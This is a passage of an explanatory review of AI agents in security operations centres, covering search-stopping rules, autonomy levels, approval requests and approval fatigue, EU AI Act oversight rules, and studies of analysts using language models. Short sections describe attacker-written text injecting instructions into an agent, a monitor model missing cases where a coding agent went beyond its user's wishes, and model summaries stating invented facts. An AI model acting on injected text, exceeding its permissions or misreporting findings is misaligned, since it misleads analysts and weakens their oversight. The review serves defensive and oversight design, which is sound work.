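
### When to stop searching, and what missing evidence means

An agent has to decide that it has searched enough before it can apply the cost rule. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives that decision to a control program, also called HESP, instead of the language model. The program keeps a list of possible causes for an alert, with a probability for each. Before deployment, a script runs every available search many times on cases with known causes and counts the results. The program uses these counts to estimate how often each result occurs under each cause, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after every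 search.

It chooses the next search by how much it can expect to learn from it:

expected gain = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(result) × *H*(after that result)

*H* is the entropy of the list, which is highest when all causes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The sum covers every result the search could return. HESP divides each search's gain by its cost and runs the search with the highest ratio. It stops when the most likely cause has a probability of at least 0.8 and at least one current search result supports it.

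One test alert reported a surge of failed logins and web errors. Nine possible causes each started with a probability of 0.11. The first search found nothing unusual about the addresses behind the traffic, which left four causes at about 0.24 each. The second found normal web requests and left three at 0.33 each. The third found that the site's administration page was open to the internet without a password, which raised the probability of that explanation to 0.97, and HESP stopped.

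Small models handled this badly on their own. In one of the studies, Llama 3.1 8B made 3,389 decisions and asked for another search every time, even when one cause had a probability above 99.9%. Once HESP could end the investigation, the same model completed 92% of cases with a correct and supported verdict. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, that share rose from 8% to 69% when HESP could end the investigation, and to 92% when HESP also chose the searches.

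HESP also completed 92% of tasks with no language model, which suggests that the small models added very little. Two of the larger models reached 100% when HESP chose the searches but let them decide when to stop, because they waited for direct confirmation. All these figures come from 24 simulated tasks in which the program knew the possible causes in advance and received results in categories such as "normal", which are much neater than real logs.

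An agent can reasonably stop searching when one cause reaches a probability of 0.8, but that is too low for closing an alert. If the leading cause is an authorised scan at 0.8, the probability of an attack could still be up to 20%. That is more than twice Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold for escalation, which was already too lenient. HESP avoids this problem by sending every verdict to a human analyst. An agent allowed to close alerts would need a separate, much stricter test for doing so.

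The tables in HESP also show how to treat a search that finds nothing. Such a result is evidence of safety only if an attack would have left something to find. For the side table, an empty search of the database log is strong evidence of safety only if the log is complete, and it is no evidence at all if the log stops before the alert.

An innocent appearance is also not enough reason to close an alert. Liu and Wang describe a recorded attack that triggered an alert about a new scheduled task on a Windows computer. The task's name and folder resembled those of genuine Windows tasks. Two searches showed that a user account had created it over the network from another machine, whereas the machines themselves had created all the comparable tasks. AIDA's instructions allow the Judge to close an alert whose own content shows no sign of an attack, which would have been a mistake here.

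When the agent cannot get the evidence, *p* stays close to its value when the alert fired. Mailbox-login alerts were benign all 433 times in the ALERT-BENCH sample, so *p* may still be low enough to close the alert. For an administrator login a few hours after a laptop on the same network downloaded malware, *p* is high enough to escalate straight away. If a colleague could supply the missing fact, such as whether maintenance was planned, the agent should ask them instead.

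AIDA has no verdict for such cases, since the Judge must eventually call every alert malicious or benign. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave their agent a third option, "uncertain". With identical instructions, they ran four models 100 times each on logs from an attack and 100 times each on harmless logs from the same web server. No model called the attack benign in more than 4% of runs. On the harmless logs, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" in 10% of runs, Google's Gemma 3 in 48%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in all of them. The test used a single scenario with an invented alert, but a SOC that escalates every "uncertain" verdict could still see its queue multiply just from switching models. It would do better to have the agent name the missing record and explain how it could change the verdict.

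Sometimes an agent lacks the record it needs for every alert of one type. Amazon's agent had only CloudTrail, which logs the commands that users and programs send to Amazon's cloud but not what runs inside a machine. On alerts about malicious files, the agent escalated just over half of the benign cases, a larger share than for any other type. Begimher and colleagues blame the limited logs for the poor performance on this type and plan to add records from the machines.

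## Which actions need an analyst's approval

The agents in the benchmarks only searched logs and returned a verdict. An agent that can also isolate a laptop or disable an account may do harm even when its verdict is reasonable.

Suppose at 02:00 an agent finds a login to the finance director's account from a country where the company has no office. A minute later, someone using the account sets up a rule that forwards the director's email to an outside address. The agent proposes disabling the account. This could stop a thief who may be preparing a fraudulent payment, but it could also lock out the director, who may be abroad closing a deal.

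### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for an AI system in a SOC, adapted from the levels of driving automation. Each level corresponds to a range of values for autonomy, *A*, which runs from 0 to 1. The last column of the table applies the levels to the finance director's account.

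| Level | *A* | What the agent may do | The account at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Nothing | An analyst finds the login in the logs and disables the account |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Rank alerts and recommend actions | The agent recommends disabling the account, and an analyst decides |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Carry out routine steps, but wait for approval of critical ones | The agent prepares the change and waits for a yes |
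| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carry out defined tasks alone, and call an analyst when something is uncertain or new | The agent disables the account, and an analyst can reverse it |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Run the whole response, which analysts audit from time to time | The agent disables the account, restores access later and writes the report |

Approval requests belong mainly to Level 2. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a tool that isolates infected computers by itself but waits for an analyst when a critical server or a privileged account is involved. In security, a "privileged" account usually means one with administrator rights, like the one the attacker used at Capita. A finance director may have no such rights and still be able to approve large payments. A SOC that copied the example word for word might let its agent disable the director's account without asking. The list of actions that need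 approval should also reflect what each account is used for.

### The formula and its evidence

Mohsin and colleagues calculate autonomy from the complexity of the task (*C*), its risk (*R*) and the analysts' trust in the system (*T*), each between 0 and 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is itself a weighted average of how well the system explains itself (*E*), how well it has performed (*P*) and how certain it is (1 − *U*, where *U* is its uncertainty):

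*T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*)

The human share of control is whatever remains, 1 − *A*.

The paper gives no values for the weights and no method for measuring complexity or risk, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose both λ weights are 0.5, and disabling the director's account has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8. With trust at 0.2, autonomy is 0.52 and the agent has to ask. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.70 and the agent acts under supervision, and with trust at 0.9, it is 0.94 and the agent acts almost alone. With full trust, the formula gives full autonomy for every action, however risky. A good record makes a mistake less likely, but locking out the wrong person would still do just as much harm.

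There are also two smaller faults. The λ weights don't have to add up to one, so autonomy can be as low as −1. The ranges for the levels have gaps, so a value of 0.65 doesn't belong to any level.

The more serious problem is that *R* is a single number, although the agent faces two conflicting risks. It has reason to ask first because acting could disrupt the business, but reason to act because the attacker could do more damage while it waits. Suppose a fast attack raises *R* from 0.8 to 1.0, with trust at 0.5. Autonomy falls from 0.70 to 0.65, which moves the agent towards asking even though the speed of the attack leaves little time for an answer. The formula has no term for that speed or how easily an analyst can undo the action.

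The evidence comes from a simulated SOC for a port, where Mohsin and colleagues used CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. In each exercise, four attackers faced ten defenders. The scenarios included false readings from depth sensors, a hijacked conveyor belt and an attack on a driverless train. Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation times from three hours to one, and response times from eight hours to 90 minutes.

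The paper describes no control group, though, and the defenders learned how to work with CyberAlly as the exercises went on, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the assistant. The exercises didn't test the formula either, since the paper reports no value of *A* for any decision and doesn't compare the same attack at different levels. Analysts did have to reverse some unintended blocks, but the paper doesn't give the number.

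### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), start from the work instead of a formula. They list 29 functions of a SOC and sort them by the kind of thinking and the amount of attention each one needs. They also note whether one analyst can do it alone, whether it takes several people in the SOC, or whether it involves the rest of the business. They then define four roles for agents:

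- An *Assistant* (Levels 1–2) recommends and summarises but never acts.
- An *Auto-Pilot* (Levels 2–3) carries out predefined actions under stable conditions.
- A *Companion* (Levels 3–4) works through difficult cases together with an analyst.
- An *Operator* (Level 4 and above) decides and acts within set limits, for example to contain an attack in real time.

Yaich and colleagues separate choosing a security action from carrying it out. Carrying it out takes only one analyst and little thought, so they consider it a strong candidate for automation. Choosing the action takes slow thinking, close attention and often more than one person. An approval request about the director's account should therefore list the alternatives to disabling it and let the analyst choose, because an analyst who only has to click "disable" adds very little.

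But the tasks are sorted by how hard they are for a person, which can differ greatly from how much harm a mistake would do. Disabling an account is equally easy whether or not a deal depends on that account. Yaich and colleagues leave testing the roles to future work, and their text doesn't assign each function to a role.

The two proposals also differ on who should approve an agent's actions. Mohsin and colleagues have Tier 2 analysts approve account lockdowns, while Yaich and colleagues have Tier 1 analysts approve containment actions. The difference matters overnight, when a Tier 1 analyst may be the only person on shift.

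### Ask first, act first, or take a temporary step

The two risks can be compared directly. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls the account, *L* the extra loss if the agent waits for an answer, and *D* the loss from locking out the real director until an analyst restores access. Acting first is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and an analyst answers within 15 minutes. The amounts below are invented.

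| Situation | *L* | *D* | *p* × *L* | (1 − *p*) × *D* | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder is only reading old email, and the director may be closing a deal abroad | £5,000 | £200,000 | £3,500 | £60,000 | Approval before the act |
| The intruder is sending payment instructions, and the director has nothing planned | £100,000 | £500 | £70,000 | £150 | Act, then notify |
| The intruder is sending payment instructions, and the director may be closing a deal abroad | £100,000 | £200,000 | £70,000 | £60,000 | Temporary step, then approval |

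In the third case, the two expected losses are so close that a small error in *p* would reverse the answer. The agent should look for a way to stop most of the attack without disrupting the director much. It could end all of the account's open sessions, require a new login with a second factor such as a code on the director's phone, and switch off the forwarding rule. This would delay the real director by a minute or two and lock out an intruder who had only the password. The agent would then ask for permission to disable the account completely.

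This step would fail against an intruder who also controls the second factor. It also shows the intruder that they have been noticed, and they may switch to another account that the SOC hasn't found. That is a reason for the agent to ask first in the slow case, where an analyst has time to check how far the attack has spread.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on its consequences. An analyst can re-enable an account in a minute but can't recover a deal that fell through while it was disabled. Other actions can't be undone at all. Wiping the director's laptop, for example, could destroy files and evidence, so it should always need approval. Waiting for approval adds little risk once the agent has isolated the laptop from the network.

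A notice sent after an agent acts is useful only if it reaches someone who can reverse the action. It should state what the agent did, when and why, and how to undo it.

### If nobody answers

Mohsin and colleagues mention "fallback protocols" as a safeguard but don't describe any. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running where no user can answer, the program shuts down.

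Stopping is usually a safe default for coding, because unfinished code does not get worse overnight. In a SOC, the attacker keeps working while the agent waits. The SOC therefore needs to choose a default for each type of action in advance, together with whoever is responsible for the affected system. An outsourced SOC would also need its client's permission. For the director's account, the sequence could be:

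1. *02:00.* The agent ends the open sessions, requires a new login and switches off the forwarding rule. It sends the analyst on shift an approval request that states what will happen at 02:20 if nobody answers.
2. *02:10.* The agent phones an on-call manager outside the shift, because a reminder to the same team may go unanswered, as it did at Capita.
3. *02:20.* The agent disables the account, unless the finance department has registered a deal for that night. In that case it leaves the account open, asks the bank or payment system to hold new payments, and keeps calling.
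4. *Afterwards.* The agent tells the director by phone or text message how to regain access, since the intruder may be reading the email. It keeps the request open until a person confirms or reverses the action.

The temporary restrictions should stay in place until someone reviews them. If they expired after an hour without an answer, the attacker would only have to wait for them to end. The agent should never treat silence as approval for an irreversible action, so it would not wipe the laptop however long it waited.

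Attackers can also exploit a default that lets the agent act. Someone who learned the rule could fake suspicious logins to make the agent lock out the whole board on the night of a takeover bid. Limiting automatic actions to, say, three accounts an hour would reduce that danger. But a real attack on many accounts would also reach the limit, so the agent should call several people as soon as the limit is reached.

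### Disruption, delay and approval fatigue

One reason to require approval is false positives. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, an agent that disabled an account for each of AIDA's benign escalations would lock out about 117 people a day. An analyst may also know something that isn't in any log, such as where the director is this week.

One objection to requiring approval is delay, since a request can wait in a queue for as long as Capita's alert did. Another is that people who approve requests all day stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

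The best recent figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), show that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or take a similar step, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

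In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model that checks actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed only six that testers had refused.

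Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The automatic check did less well in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

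Coding users are an imperfect stand-in for security analysts. They asked for the work and want it finished, whereas an analyst's job is to be suspicious. Most of the approval requests they see concern small, routine commands, while an analyst may see only a few requests to disable an account in a shift. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an analyst who has to explain a mistake. For a coding user, the dangerous mistake is nearly always a careless approval, but an analyst can do as much harm by carelessly refusing. On the other hand, a tired analyst alone at 02:00 with a full queue has even less time to read than a programmer. The decline over a session is probably the finding most likely to carry over to a SOC, though the exact percentages may not.

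Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people read plans and object to them. A SOC agent might therefore do better to send one request covering the sessions, the forwarding rule, the payments and the account, instead of four separate ones.

Adding a person does not automatically improve a decision. A meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Yaich and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly on decision tasks. Approval is most useful when the analyst has information or authority that the agent lacks. The analyst will seldom have either when an ordinary laptop contacts a known malware server, so it makes more sense for the agent to act first and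 notify the analyst afterwards.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to match their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. The system's provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

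For most high-risk systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action in advance. An agent that acts first and notifies an analyst could comply if the analyst can intervene effectively.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little to address design and context as causes of automation bias. That criticism seems justified for approval requests, because the provider can warn analysts about automation bias, but the SOC decides how many requests each analyst gets and how many people work the night shift.

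The requirements do not apply yet. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14* that reflects the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028.

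Most SOC agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Under *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but is not binding, and this one covers only the critical-infrastructure category. An agent also used to evaluate employees, for example, would need a separate assessment.

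The position is less clear for a SOC that protects industrial equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, narrowed the definition of a safety component to focus on risks to health, safety and property. But it still counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers after it detected abnormal commands to the parts that regulate speed and unloading. If isolating controllers by mistake could cause an accident, the agent might be classed as high-risk even if it is described as a cybersecurity tool.

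## What analysts ask of language models, and what they will not delegate

Three studies give some idea of what analysts need to know when they are asked for help. One used a log of analysts' questions to a chatbot, one used interviews, and one was an experiment with real incidents. The difference matters because people don't always work the way they describe in an interview, and a log of questions doesn't show what anyone did with the answers.

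### What 3,090 queries were about

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. According to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*, the analysts worked at SOCs in Ireland and Canada for eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. All of them volunteered, and just over half were in Tier 1. Three researchers sorted the queries by task.

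| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and text-matching patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Understanding tools and software | 163 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
| Attacks and threats | 141 | 5% |
| Log searches and data processing | 120 | 4% |
| Alerts and logs | 34 | 1% |
| Everything else | 514 | 17% |

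Analysts typically pasted in a command and asked what it did. Some pasted in a draft and wrote "make this better". Most exchanges ended after one to three queries. In 75 queries, analysts only thanked the model.

Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. The share was 3% for commands, and those requests came from just seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves, and recommend that tools show log excerpts by default and leave out labels such as "malicious".

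The data don't fully support that recommendation. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it rarely had the facts needed for a verdict. Analysts might well ask more of an agent that has already searched the logs. They also requested threat assessments much more often for email rules, in 13 of 61 queries. Those numbers are small, but an email rule is easier to judge without further context, particularly if it forwards messages to an outside address.

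When explaining a command, GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next, though nobody had asked it for a verdict. The study doesn't show whether analysts followed that advice or whether the answers were correct.

Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but excluding them did not change the two most common tasks. Some analysts gave up quickly, one after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Ndichu and colleagues classify the study as not yet replicated.

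### Which tasks practitioners would hand over

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. Each participant suggested uses for language models and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow and argued against it. The researchers sorted the suggestions into 15 uses in six groups.

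| Group | Uses include | What practitioners thought |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing scripts and detection rules | Good for a first draft of a script, but rules require knowledge of the customer's network |
| Detection | Finding anomalies in logs, recognising phishing | Low feasibility for anomalies, promising for phishing |
| Incident analysis | Triage, malware analysis, threat hunting | Useful as assistance, but not ready to take over decisions |
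| Incident response | Planning, carrying out actions, writing reports | High impact and feasibility for reports, divided over automatic actions |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | Already works, with modest benefits |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat reports, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Very useful, and partly in production |

Practitioners were most comfortable giving language models language tasks, such as report writing. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic reports at the time of the interview and later put them into production. Many participants thought a model could handle repetitive triage if it had records of earlier cases, but none had such a system. One analyst who had tried triage with a language model found its answers too generic for the customers' systems.

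Participants wanted to keep incident analysis in human hands mainly because of missing context, but they also raised other objections. A red teamer said alarms must not depend on chance. A manager asked who would be responsible if a customer's files were encrypted because of a model's mistake. An engineer argued that models can't detect sophisticated attackers who use tools nobody has seen before. That is probably too strong, because a new tool can still leave familiar traces, such as an administrator login from an ordinary laptop. The study recorded these opinions but didn't test them, and some may be out of date, since the interviews began in January 2025.

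A minority were willing to go further. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. One analyst thought locking an account by mistake was a minor problem because an administrator could unlock it the next day. That is true of most accounts, but locking a finance director's account in the middle of a deal would be a serious problem.

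### The local knowledge that models lack

About half of the participants blamed unreliable answers on missing context. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the company's backup schedule. Other participants complained that models lack context about which customer's network an alert came from or which systems matter most to the business.

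An agent would have to get these facts from different places. A backup schedule or a change calendar shows what was planned, and an asset register may show what a server is for. The news that a client has just bought another company may not be written down anywhere. A more capable model would still need access to the data. According to one engineer, providing that access is the hard part, because many customers own security products that work badly together or that nobody has switched on.

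Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in security, not in language models, and may be wrong about why a model fails. The backup example is still convincing because the missing fact is specific. An agent could ask, "Is server A due to send a backup to server B tonight?" It should then store the answer so that it doesn't ask again the next night.

The stored answer should be limited to the two servers, the hours and the usual size of the transfer. A theft like the one at Capita could also look like a backup, and a broader note that large transfers at night are normal could lead an agent to close the alert for it.

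### What summaries left out and got wrong

Practitioners rated report writing highly, and *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether incident summaries are a safe task to delegate. The study involved 18 of Google's security analysts, most of whom had more than ten years' experience. It used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, hidden cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, received the record of each closed investigation without its final summary and wrote a new one.

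In 211 comparisons, analysts read the record and chose between the model's summary and one that a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the colleague's in 61%. They said the model's summary contained factual errors in 42% of the comparisons, compared with 4% for the colleague's, and left out important details in 35%.

Some of these mistakes could change what the next analyst does:

- One summary omitted that the investigation had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key.
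- Another implied that the defences had stopped some malware before it ran. In fact its first stage had run, so somebody would need to check what it did.
- A third claimed that the project's owner was improving security, which appeared nowhere in the record.

Omissions were worst in malware incidents, where analysts complained about them in 26 of 42 comparisons. Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements, because they give the reader nothing to look up. Human summaries had gaps too. In 41% of the comparisons, analysts praised the model's version for including relevant details, many of which their colleague had left out.

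Some of the omissions were probably caused by the instructions, which required two or three sentences that a junior colleague could understand, without technical words, code or dates. An escalation to a Tier 2 analyst needs much of what they excluded. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. But the task was easier than an agent's usual work in one respect, because the investigation was over and the record contained everything the summary needed.

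Kramer and colleagues then had analysts edit 75 of the model's drafts. The analysts typically changed about a quarter of the text and made at least one factual correction in 59% of the drafts. That is more than the 42% in the first test, perhaps because people read more closely when editing than when choosing between two versions.

Two analysts who had not taken part earlier compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%. This is encouraging, but the editors had an advantage because they knew they were in an experiment and had a list of what a good summary contains, while the originals were written during normal work. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment, but the two reviewers didn't judge those.

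The analysts who did the editing were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought drafts led to better summaries, five thought writing from scratch did, and three saw no difference. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Several analysts disliked having to check every fact.

One participant valued writing summaries because it forces them to step back and check that they have followed every lead. A SOC loses that check if an agent writes the summary and the analyst only approves it. For important cases, the analyst could write the conclusion before seeing the agent's version.

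### Text that the attacker wrote

An attacker can also cause a summary to be wrong. An agent reads file names, email subjects, web addresses and entries in online forms, and an attacker can choose the wording of all of these. The text may contain instructions aimed at the model (prompt injection) or a false explanation, such as a file name that suggests routine maintenance.

Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed participants, but many raised it themselves. One analyst said no reliable defence exists. Participants cited public demonstrations, so the interviews are better evidence of concern than of how often such attacks succeed against SOCs.

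An agent misled by an attacker's text may leave that text out of its summary. A request for help should therefore link each important claim to the original record, show the relevant lines unedited, and mark any text from outside the organisation. The analyst needs to be able to open the record directly in the SIEM, because if the same agent fetched it, the agent would still control what the analyst sees.

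### From false alarms to missed attacks

Practitioners' growing worry about missed attacks makes sense, because those mistakes are harder to notice than false alarms. An analyst who opens a false alarm can recognise it, but if an analyst accepts a model's wrong "benign" verdict, the SOC may not learn of the mistake until the damage appears.

Participants rated five risks of language models: over-reliance, invented facts, bias, data leaks and declining performance over time. Almost all put over-reliance at the top. Participants thought analysts rely on a model too much when they lack experience, are tired or short of time, or have grown used to its being right. They also mentioned persuasive wording and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. One manager expected people to skip a review because the model had worked well so far, then skip another, until the model was making most of the decisions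 without anyone noticing.

Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That is reasonable for a single alert, but too many escalations can leave alerts about real attacks unopened in the queue.

Participants said that models help junior staff most, but some thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. The analysts who use models most may therefore be the least able to correct them.

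### Which safeguards would survive a busy shift

Practitioners often recommend safeguards they don't use. Nearly all suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, but only one reported using it. They advised keeping models on the organisation's own machines or in a private cloud, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. Most called for human review, while a few admitted they don't always check a model's output. One head of security said employees had forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

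These are still participants' own accounts, and may understate how often they skip checks. The eSentire logs record behaviour directly, but they contain only the questions analysts asked. To find out whether analysts open the evidence before they accept an answer, researchers need click records or an observer in the room. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers observed in person by working as analysts in the SOC they studied.

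Thurner and colleagues didn't test any safeguard under time pressure, and they suggest that others do. Until someone does, a rough way to judge each safeguard is by how much work it leaves to the analyst on shift.

| Safeguard | What it needs during a busy shift | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst checks every output | Time to reopen the evidence | Probably not for long |
| Two people must agree | A second analyst who is free | Not on a one-person shift |
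| A second model checks the first | Nothing from the analyst | Yes, but both models may make the same mistake |
| The model gets better local information | Nothing, if someone keeps the records current | Yes, but analysts may trust the model even more |
| The model gives reasons and sources | Time to open the sources | Only in part |
| The model shows its confidence | A glance | Yes, but a wrong figure could mislead |
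| Policies and awareness training | Remembering the rule when the queue is long | Weakly |
| Automatic tests before each update | Nothing from the analyst | Yes, for errors that someone thought to test |
| Training a model on the SOC's own data | Nothing from the analyst | Yes, but no participant had done it |

Checking every output is the most popular safeguard, but it is also among those that fail most easily. In Anthropic's test, coders became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on. Requiring two people to agree works better for decisions that can wait, and one participant's SOC uses it to approve new playbooks.

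A second model can review the first model's decisions without getting tired, but AIDA's reviewers mainly removed false alarms. If a SOC is worried about missed attacks, the second model should focus on alerts that the first marks for closure.

Reasons and sources help only if the analyst reads them. One participant warned that a model's citations aren't always reliable, and another that its reasoning can sound convincing when the answer is wrong. An agent can save the analyst a search by placing the two or three decisive log lines next to the verdict in its request.

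Kramer and colleagues suggest that analysts regularly review a sample of summaries, because tired editors will miss some errors. A SOC could also review a sample of the alerts that an agent has closed. Analysts would be more likely to do this review if it were scheduled outside the busy shift, but a random sample would rarely contain a missed attack. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA closes about 9,870 and misses an attack alert roughly once every three days. Checking 100 random closures a day would take nearly 17 hours and would find a missed attack alert less than twice a year.

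The sample should therefore favour closures based on little evidence, such as those in which the agent's searches found nothing. The SOC could also replay alerts from known attacks without telling the analysts on shift. That would show how often the agent closes a real attack, and how often an analyst accepts a wrong verdict when the queue is long.

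## A university SOC's AI companion: which evidence analysts used

Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months. They kept field notes and built an agent to take over the most repetitive part of the job. Other analysts used the agent on real alerts during the last four months. The resulting study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, compares the agent's draft reports with the reports analysts filed under their own names. Unlike the eSentire logs, this comparison shows what analysts did with the agent's answers.

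Most of the SOC's other analysts were students too, working 10 to 20 hours a week alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. Each alert arrived as a ticket, the record a SOC uses to track a case. To close a ticket, an analyst had to write a report and attach the evidence.

### From an address to a person

The doctoral students found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab into the next and waiting for results, and only a small part of it deciding what the results meant. The students therefore automated the lookups and left the decision to the analyst.

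In an earlier workshop paper about the same agent, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, follow one real alert from November 2025. It reported that a machine at the university had contacted a server linked to a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access. The agent worked through five lookups:

1. It found the matching traffic in Splunk, one of the SOC's log systems.
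2. It checked the server on VirusTotal, a website that collects the verdicts of many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its IP address.
3. It searched a second log system, Microsoft Sentinel, for the machine's internal address, because the address in the alert was the one that the university's network shows to the outside.
4. It looked up the internal address in the DHCP records. DHCP lends addresses to devices for a limited time, so this search has to match the time of the alert. The records gave the device's name and hardware address.
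5. It looked up the device in the university's directory and found the owner.

The agent concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended containing it and blocking the server. Each lookup in a chain like this depends on an earlier one, so a wrong time in the fourth step could put the wrong person's name in the report.

All the agent's tools were read-only. It could retrieve tickets, search logs and look up addresses, but it could not close a ticket or disable an account. A failed run wasted an investigation but changed nothing in the SOC's systems. The agent ran on a computer inside the SOC and mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from Z.ai, so that names and internal addresses would stay on the university's network.

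The doctoral students first used the agent for their own tickets. In late April 2026, they opened it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced enough. Use was voluntary. By the end of July, six analysts had run 108 tickets through it, but three accounted for 100, so the results mostly reflect those three analysts' habits.

### Why correct text was not enough

The first version of the agent reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, they ran only three tickets through the agent.

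On 28 May, the researchers added screenshots to the draft reports. Whenever the agent looked something up, a separate program opened the corresponding web page and captured it. Analysts became noticeably more willing to use the agent, and their use of it rose from about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

The researchers' explanation is that the screenshots let an analyst confirm a claim in the draft without redoing the work. When a model writes that 17 products flagged a domain, the reader can't tell whether it read that number or made it up. The browser program took the screenshot, and the model could not have produced it because it handled only text.

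Convenience may also have played a part. Analysts always attached screenshots to their own reports, and reviewers expected them. With an agent that supplied only text, analysts still had to take the screenshots themselves, which was part of the tedious work the agent was supposed to remove. The study can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers also scored how much of each draft's wording survived in the final report. Two reports on the same alert share so many names and addresses that even one written without the draft scores about 50%. The median score was 50% before the screenshots and 96.7% afterwards. The earlier median comes from only three tickets, so the researchers don't treat it as a proper baseline. The growth in use is better evidence, but analysts were also gaining practice with the agent, and the researchers kept improving it.

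Analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots in 95 of the 105 later tickets. But they added their own images to 51 of the full 108 tickets, so the agent's evidence was often incomplete or not quite what they wanted.

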